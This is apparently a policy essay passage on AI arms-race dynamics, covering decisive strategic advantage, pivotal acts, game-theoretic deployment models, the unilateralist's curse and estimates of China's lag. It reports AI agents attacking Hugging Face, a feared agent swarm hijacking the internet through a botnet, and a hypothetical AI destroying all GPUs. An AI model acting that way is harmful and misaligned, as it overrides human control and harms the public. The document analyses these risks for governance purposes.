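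Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that even a 95% effective first strike would leave the strategic situation unchanged. If 95% is the share of weapons destroyed, an enemy with 400 warheads would have 20 left, and if it is the chance of complete success, the attacker would accept a one-in-twenty risk of full retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that Coates, in a forthcoming paper, also considers a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, because a set of demanding technical conditions would all have to hold before the expected harm from retaliation became tolerable.

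Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical for a state with a large enough lead. A hypothetical case from OpenAI shows how that might happen. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030, the world would have about a century's worth of progress at the old rate by 2040, before the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. Those submarines deter an attack only as long as they are hard to find.

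Much of this disagreement is about timing. States can respond to better sensors with more decoys and better hiding places, but only if they have time to build them. The attacker also needs time to turn ideas into factories and working weapons. Superintelligence might still find a method nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair reason to avoid certainty, but it doesn't show that such a method exists.

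AI could give a state a large military advantage without giving it decisive superiority. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such an advantage would matter a great deal, but a losing state could survive it and catch up later. That justifies some speed, but not the extreme risks that people might accept to avoid permanent domination.

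### Who would misuse the advantage

Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. He shared the common fear of permanent dictatorship, which Rendall and colleagues call reasonable. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and loyal machines would free them from that dependence.

They also point out that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home. An elected leader who controlled an obedient AI workforce would also need fewer human officials, which would weaken an important check on power in a democracy. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that if AI really gave its owner godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

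Democracies still start with courts, elections and a free press, which give them a better chance of restraining whoever controls the AI. To make the premise convincing, its supporters would have to show who could give the AI orders, who could refuse them, and whether those limits would survive a wartime emergency. A general comparison of democracy and dictatorship doesn't settle these questions. It also gives one American company no reason to hurry ahead of another, unless the first is clearly more careful or would be more willing to accept public control.

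### Whether speed reduces the danger

Suppose racing subtracts r from the chance of domination by a rival and adds s to the chance of an AI catastrophe. If domination would cause a loss D and a catastrophe a loss X, racing reduces expected harm only if rD is greater than sX. If a catastrophe that killed everyone were five times as bad as domination, racing would have to cut the chance of domination by more than five percentage points for every point it added to the chance of catastrophe. Nobody knows these figures, but people who favour speed need to argue that r is large and s is small.

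Aschenbrenner argues that a lead can make AI development safer. A country that is two months ahead can't risk stopping when something looks wrong, but a country that is two years ahead can "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time on alignment. This is his best argument, because it also appeals to people who mainly fear an accident. But it works only if the leader does slow down when necessary. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it seeks global AI dominance but shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

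They also question the next step in Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. For that to work, China would have to let America reach superintelligence first without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation that America could withstand.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps and her colleagues offer a different defence of speed, which does not depend on anyone winning. They argue that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. They compare it to 1945–1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster transition would shorten the dangerous period. AGI might then help governments avoid misunderstandings, for instance by simulating how an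 enemy would react to sanctions or a blockade.

Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as published tests and the amount of computing power in use. A race makes this less likely because each side has reasons to hide what it knows, and she admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not. Her argument therefore supports fast development in the open by several countries much better than it supports one country's dash for dominance. The argument also depends on how much time is left. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts in the same collection that computers will do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, the period of uncertainty will be short anyway, so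 hurrying would shorten it very little.

Brundage thinks competition is already making companies less careful. Outside testing of a new model tends to last days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He grants that some of the change comes from better testing procedures. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wrote in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

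Speed also leaves less time for research. *Against racing to AGI* considers a case in which racing makes AI development twice as fast. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it for safety work, before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are little use to a developer that won't stop when a model fails them.

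Aligned AI might do much of this research itself, as a supporter of racing could reply, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that solving alignment would remove only one of the dangers. A person or group could use a perfectly obedient system to seize power, and fear of such a system could start a war. Rapid change could also break institutions faster than people can repair them, or lead people to hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer control the outcome. Laws and treaties would still take time because better software doesn't make legislators deliberate much faster.

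*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, reduces the case against racing to three dangers: America could lose, the race could start a war, or both sides could lose control of what they build. The first is easy to overlook, but at most one side can win, so a country that starts a race to avoid domination may instead hasten its rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to war. They find it hard to imagine either China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they suspect many officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think the risk would be much higher if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

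The evidence cited for loss of control is mixed. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but a review found it hard to be very confident either way. Supporters of racing can reasonably say that nobody has shown a catastrophe to be likely. But their case requires the added risk to be small compared with the danger that speed removes, and they haven't shown that it is.

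### Whether racing creates the race

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A country would race only if it believed superintelligence gave the winner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true and its rivals know it, they have a strong reason to attack before the country finishes. If they don't attack, the winner may lose control of a system it built in a hurry. And if it keeps control, its government gains enough power to escape the democratic limits that the race was supposed to protect.

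This argument is strong against people who are certain that advanced AI would give a decisive advantage, but much weaker against those who only think it possible, because a rival that doubts the advantage is unlikely to start a war over it. But such a rival also has less reason to race, which weakens the case for racing against it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to work out when racing makes sense. Two sides each decide whether to race, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for one side. The first column gives the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. In the second, the authors lower the value of both sides racing because of the risks this adds. In the third, they also lower the value of racing alone because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

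| Outcome for one side | As supporters of racing see it | Counting the risks of a race | Also doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two columns, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is no longer always better in the third column, because racing alone is worth no more there than mutual restraint. That is correct, but restraint still isn't the better choice, because racing never does worse in that column and does better if the rival races.

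The case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether one side's choice affects the other's. Let p be the chance that the rival races if this side races, and q the chance that it races if this side holds back. With the numbers in the third column, racing is worth 3 − 2p on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3q, so holding back is better if q is less than two thirds of p. If the rival is certain to race when this side does, p is 1, and holding back is better as long as q is below two thirds. With the numbers that supporters of racing use, q must be below one third. If this side's choice doesn't affect the rival's, p equals q, and racing is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to take the exact numbers seriously, but the comparison still shows why it matters whether racing provokes a rival.

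Some people think that a country that races convinces others that they have to race too. A RAND modelling study gives more support to the view that others would race anyway. It suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the dangers. If so, one country's restraint would do little by itself, though an agreement might do a lot.

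The evidence doesn't show that China is certain to race. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China isn't obviously trying to beat America to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that mostly American sources had built up the story of such a race. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race for survival either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. All this could change quickly, and a secret Chinese programme might leave few public traces. But America could also help cause the race it fears. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that countries could enter an all-out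 race merely because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

Several companies, by contrast, are plainly competing already, and one company's decision to wait may not change much. Google released four frontier models in the same autumn that Anthropic delayed its next one. Google had probably planned those releases before it knew of the delay, so they are only weak evidence that a careful company can't count on its competitors to follow its example.

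### Which premises carry the argument

The argument depends mostly on the claim about decisive strategic advantage, because it is hard to justify a risk of extinction to avoid anything less than permanent domination. Military exercises would be better evidence on this claim than tests of AI models. If AI could repeatedly track submarines and mobile launchers even when crews did everything they could to hide them, Fearon's doubts would look much weaker. Failure to track them would count against racing, provided the newest systems also failed.

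The claim that China would race whatever the United States did is almost as important, because the better choice in the game can depend on whether it is true. Signs that it is true would include a secret state project, the use of the country's best chips mainly for that project, and restrictions on where its researchers could travel or work. The strongest sign would be China continuing to accelerate after a US slowdown that it could verify.

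Supporters of speed also need evidence that a leader would use its lead for safety. The delays by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 provide some, though neither company had a lead close to two years.

### Pivotal acts

The most extreme form of decisive action is a pivotal act, in which one developer uses powerful AI, once and without permission, to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger of misaligned AI, gave the main reason for it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that as chips and methods improve, more groups will be able to build a system that could kill everyone. If the leading developers all hold back, others will build one later. Something therefore has to stop every group, including the most reckless, and Yudkowsky did not expect governments to do so in time.

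Yudkowsky's example was an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI models. He meant it to show how much power the task would take, not as a real plan. He also argued that any system strong enough to do the job would be very dangerous, so the developer would have to align it first, and he thought nobody was close to knowing how.

This version of the argument treats any careless developer as a deadly threat, so it applies even without a hostile dictatorship. But it depends on a stronger claim about alignment, because a system that acts against the whole world has to work as intended the first time, while a company can sell an ordinary product that sometimes fails.

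Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act does harm. Outsiders who learn that a laboratory intends to force its will on everyone have good reason to fear it, and may race against it or try to shut it down. The plan also damages trust inside the laboratory, where colleagues have to worry about who will control the system. Critch also thought that one group does not have to bring about an outcome alone just because the world needs it. For example, developers could use AI to demonstrate the danger convincingly, and governments could then control the hardware by lawful means.

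The best reply is that demonstrations may not be enough. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022) that governments often fail to learn from disasters. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Events in 2026 partly support him. Rendall and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Trump administration still cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason to oppose AI regulation. The attack had more effect on OpenAI itself, though.

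Soares's reply gives good reason to doubt that governments will act in time, but it doesn't make a pivotal act more likely to succeed. A laboratory that destroyed the world's chips would have attacked several nuclear powers, so it would face all the problems Fearon describes. Governments could also build new chips. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to watch every factory and be ready to use force for many years, which would amount to ruling the world. If several laboratories were able to attempt a pivotal act, the first to try might well be the one that most overestimated the safety of its own system.

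Yudkowsky himself now favors a different approach, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) he and Soares call for an international ban on building superintelligence, enforced by governments.

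## How competition changes the best time to deploy

Until governments enforce such a ban, a developer with a powerful but unproven system still has to choose when to deploy it. Each month of safety work makes the system less dangerous but gives a rival another month to deploy first. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how a developer might weigh these effects.

### How long to wait

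Suppose the system would carry a risk a of catastrophe if the developer deployed it today, and safety work reduces that risk at a rate of k a month. After T months the remaining risk is a·exp(−kT). Meanwhile a rival deploys first at a rate of h a month, so the chance that it has still not done so after T months is exp(−hT). If the rival gets there first, the expected loss is l, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 1. This covers both an accident with the rival's system and domination by the rival. A developer that plans to wait T months therefore faces an expected loss of

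a·exp(−(h + k)T) + l·(1 − exp(−hT))

The first part is the risk from the developer's own system, which counts only if no rival has deployed by the time it deploys. The second part is the loss if a rival has already deployed.

To find the best wait, call the remaining risk r and consider one more month. Safety work would remove about kr of the risk. But the rival might deploy during that month, and the developer would then suffer l instead of r, which adds about h(l − r) to the expected loss. Waiting is worthwhile as long as kr is greater than h(l − r), so the developer should deploy once r has fallen to hl/(h + k). The time this takes is

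T* = (1/k)·ln[(h + k)a/(hl)]

If the result is negative, the best wait is zero.

Let a be 0.10, k 0.10, h 0.02 and l 0.30. The developer should then deploy when the risk has fallen from 10% to 5%, which takes about 6.9 months. There is a 13% chance that the rival deploys in the meantime. Waiting this long lowers the expected loss from 10% to about 8.2%, and nearly half of that comes from the rival. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these numbers.

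| Case | Best wait | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 6.9 months | 8.2% |
| Faster rival (h = 0.05) | None | 10% |
| Second rival like the first (h = 0.04) | 1.5 months | 9.9% |
| Slower safety work (k = 0.04) | None | 10% |
| Rival as careful as the developer (l = 0.10) | 17.9 months | 4.2% |
| Rival that slows down too (h = 0.01) | 13.0 months | 6.1% |

With the starting numbers, waiting gains nothing unless safety work reduces the risk by more than 4% a month. If the work achieves nothing, the developer should deploy at once, unless its own system is more dangerous than the rival's, in which case it shouldn't deploy at all. The work can also fail to reduce the risk because the developer keeps making the system more powerful. *Against racing to AGI* describes a simple model by Joe Carlsmith in which a system is safe only while its capability stays within the range that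 safety research can handle. If the capability and the limit of that range increase by the same amount during a delay, the developer is no safer.

A careful rival makes a long wait much more attractive. If the rival's risk also fell every month, the developer would never deploy under the formula, because it leaves out the potential benefits of a safe system. A rival that responds to restraint has a similar effect. At h = 0.05, a developer should deploy immediately if the rival will hurry regardless, but if waiting leads the rival to slow to h = 0.02, the best wait is again almost seven months.

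The model also assumes that deploying first removes the danger from the rival. That might be true if the first system gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage or protected everyone else, but an ordinary product launch wouldn't stop the rival from launching its own system. If deploying first prevented only half the loss from the rival, l would effectively be 0.15. The best wait would then double to 13.9 months, and even against the faster rival it would be 6.9 months.

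A rival is also not equally likely to deploy in every month. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model countries that may deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. The leader's first months of waiting may then add little danger, and the number of such months depends on the size of its lead.

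Mistaken beliefs can make two careful developers hurry. Suppose each has a system with a 10% risk, each thinks the other's is three times as dangerous, and h is 0.05. Both deploy immediately. Under the formula, each would have waited about 11 months if it had known that the other's system was no riskier than its own. Karnofsky warns that developers will tend to consider their own systems the safer ones, and that tendency could lead them to deploy sooner.

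### Racing to the precipice

So far we have assumed that the rival's speed is fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning.

In the model, each team starts with a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.2. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.3 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

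A success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to each of the others, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams reduces its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the reduction only adds a risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

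Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster with µ set to 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
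| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here, as does a larger gain from skipping precautions. If µ doubles to 2, capability matters more and that gain shrinks, so the three figures for two teams at full enmity fall to 0%, 33% and 42%. However, adding teams can make the race safer when µ is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and with enough teams the winner is unlikely to be weak.

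Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up would have to choose s − Δ to draw level. Doing so is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

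The high percentages come mostly from the assumptions. Full enmity means that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which few people would say of two companies in the same country. The teams also choose once and never see what the others have done, so they can't slow down together, or speed up to punish a team that breaks an agreement.

### More rivals and higher stakes

Later models mostly support the warning about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda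 explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate".

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra money on safety, but once the number of firms passes the critical number, it makes disaster more likely. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding promises to go slowly, and a cautious publicly funded project can each help in some circumstances. A firm that credibly promises to slow down gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, and in the simple model that response lengthened the best wait.

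*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar game between two countries to argue that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. If a country that races wins, it has an 85% chance of winning safely. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much more the winner gets than the loser. If two evenly matched countries both hold back, each can expect 1 − W/2. Even if racing while the other held back guaranteed victory, it would be worth only 0.85, so a country can gain by breaking the moratorium only if W is more than 0.3. A moratorium should therefore seem fairly stable to someone who thinks second place would be tolerable, but not to someone who expects the winner to dominate the world permanently.

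A greater risk of catastrophe doesn't always make rivals more careful. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of an AI race, the risk from ignoring safety falls only on the participant who ignores it, so a larger risk deters that participant. The later *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that when everyone shares the loss, the loss cancels out of each developer's decision, and developers in its model race however large the catastrophe would be. If a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system tomorrow, refusing to deploy today does not reduce the danger.

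The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival would take the same risk anyway. If the leader's restraint would postpone the danger, the size matters.

### Watching rivals and responding to them

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and examines what makes coordination hard. In the paper's model, two firms keep advancing a technology until they stop for good, and the danger comes from developing it rather than using it.

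Competition does only limited harm if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Once the risk is high enough, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. In an example with two manufacturers competing to cut costs, the firms advance the technology at most about 15% further than a firm would if its rival had never advanced. But if firms learn of a stop too slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues and the danger keeps growing. Both firms may then continue forever, which would make disaster certain.

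Faster monitoring of rivals doesn't always help firms stop early. When firms aren't sure their rivals are rational, each may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and better monitoring makes waiting more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh find that a moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore make an early stop impossible, and that it becomes possible again only when detection is very fast.

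*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms pause and resume. Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. Disaster becomes possible when the most advanced system gets ahead of this knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous a race would be. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the hazard is too small to sustain permanent pacing. Above (1 − g)α, a firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing by both cannot last. Between these values, either racing or pacing can be sustained.

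With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the middle range of hazard runs from 0.5 to 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down against a determined racer is about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. Even that small a difference can keep both firms racing. When pacing works, the leader lets the follower catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If the systems are already too far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader prefers to keep racing, so an attempt at pacing can come too late.

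These firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Faster progress in safety and more patience would also help. In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to accept embedded evaluators, who would shorten the lag that tempts rivals to speed up in secret.

The newer models seem to contradict the 2013 result that knowledge makes races more dangerous because they deal with a different kind of information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't respond to what they do. In the newer models, teams see whether a rival has kept to a slower pace and can reward or punish it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also qualifies the 2013 result. Countries that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they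 are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and have reason to compete harder. A government that publishes its rivals' test scores should therefore expect mixed results, while proof that a rival has paused is more likely to help.

A leader can also offer a laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses something by breaking it. When the rewards of winning are high, however, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

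### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can deploy too early even if none of them wants to beat the others. For example, five developers might have similar systems and want only what is best for the world. If deployment would be a mistake and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance that at least one deploys is therefore about 41%, and with ten developers it would be about 65%.

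Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general formula. If N people each independently have a probability p of making the mistake, the probability that at least one of them makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Even if no one is biased, when anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize. One of their historical examples is the release of European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced rabbits, and Thomas Austin did so because he thought they could do little harm.

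The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's cooperation. A single company that wrongly considers a joint pause unnecessary can make it fail, just as one country can block a treaty that every signatory has to ratify.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to do it. The first is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is difficult if the evidence is dangerous, and people who have the same facts may still disagree.

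The second is for each person to correct for being the optimist. A developer would estimate its system's risk on the assumption that every other developer with a similar system has decided to wait. In an example where the errors are as large as the normal variation in the value of the act, someone acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. In a group of two, each should go ahead only if the estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and in a group of four, at least one standard deviation. Real developers would have to guess most of these numbers, but they could still demand stronger evidence when more of their competitors are holding back.

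The third option is to leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote, even if one disagrees with the result. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. A problem with voting is deciding who should take part. If only those able to deploy can vote, the result favours deployment, because companies that decided against building dangerous systems have no say. Neither do the billions of other people who would have to live with the outcome.

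*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support so much conformity, as Bostrom and colleagues partly concede. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and his colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that strong pressure to conform may once have made extra independence useful. The second answer suggests the curse is a serious problem for AI companies, because the rewards for releasing a product add to the pressure to release too early. The curse is a weaker argument against employees who want to warn the public.

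The 41% figure also depends on the developers making mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone deploys will be closer to 10%. But a vote or discussion would then help little, because nobody in the group would have noticed the flaw. Evaluators who use different methods would help catch it.

### What the models leave out

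Most of these models assume that a developer can choose or measure the level of safety. Under the waiting model's rule, a developer deploys when the risk has fallen to 5%, but nobody can measure the risk of a new kind of catastrophe that precisely. Bostrom and his co-authors allow for mistaken judgements, but they leave out the profits that might encourage such mistakes.

Most of the models also treat deployment as a single event, so they can't be used to compare a full release with a small trial. A leader that deploys may speed up its rivals by giving them something to copy, but the waiting model assumes that nothing the leader does helps them catch up.

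The games above also mostly leave out governments, except as rule-makers or as players who behave like firms. A real government can seize a laboratory, protect it or attack a foreign one. It may also doubt that a rival will keep its promises after becoming stronger, which scholars of war call a commitment problem. None of the games lets a player bomb a data centre, but governments that expect to lose a race may consider it.

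## How long a leader can afford to wait

A country that is ahead in AI has less reason to consider bombing data centres, because it can use part of its lead to work on safety. Amodei argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous one would behave. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers far more, and Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

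His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators, much as some banks have government supervisors on site. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, although compliance would be hard to verify. The steps can overlap, and Anthropic immediately committed to the first.

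Only the last step would slow China down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes Amodei's warning that without it, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than their lead. If the lead is seven months and China keeps going at full speed, the United States could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before China caught up.

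According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The extra year or two he hopes for is longer than that lead, so on his own assumptions the United States can't get that time unless China also slows down or the lead grows.

### A pause rule that depends on the lead

Anthropic had already applied similar reasoning to itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for severe risks, used to include a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

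Amodei's essay is about one country's lead over another, but the February rule is about one company's lead over another, which is usually much shorter. If two companies with this rule were level, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their systems were. The rule therefore requires least when the race is closest and companies are most tempted to cut corners. One defence of the rule is that a company with no lead may achieve little by pausing, since its competitor would carry on. The rule also doesn't prevent Anthropic from being more careful than it requires, and the company did delay its next model in November.

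Amodei's second step would deal with this problem better than a promise by one company can. If all the American companies slow down together, none falls behind another, and they only have to worry about their lead over China.

### How far behind China is

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers had been unable to follow American work.

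The shorter figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. It finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a wider range. It cites Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were three to six months behind the frontier, and suggests that recent restrictions could stretch the Chinese gap to as much as nine months.

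These estimates differ partly because they compare different models. The gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between China and America, although many Chinese models are open-weight. The estimates also depend on how models are dated. Epoch uses the public release date, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which would make it roughly nine months, though the headline estimate of six to seven months seems to omit this adjustment.

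The choice of tests also changes the result. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47. Tom's Hardware notes that the Chinese models had slipped slightly on newly added tests, including one for how often a model makes things up. Converting the 18-point difference into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 47.

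ChinaTalk's longer figure is more speculative, because it describes a world in which Chinese developers could not follow American ones. It draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should be worth about 13 months. It then estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The evidence for that estimate is scarce and includes experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model. ChinaTalk reports that other estimates are broadly similar but vary a good deal.

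### Learning from the leader

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation". A cyclist who rides close behind another meets less wind, and Chinese labs similarly save effort by staying a few months behind American ones. They can read published research, use methods that American labs have already proved, and buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of the original price once these are a few months old. Spies can also steal secrets or the models themselves. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following American work has saved China somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months.

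American companies are trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who are trying to extract it. Anthropic estimates from early evidence that this has cut the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

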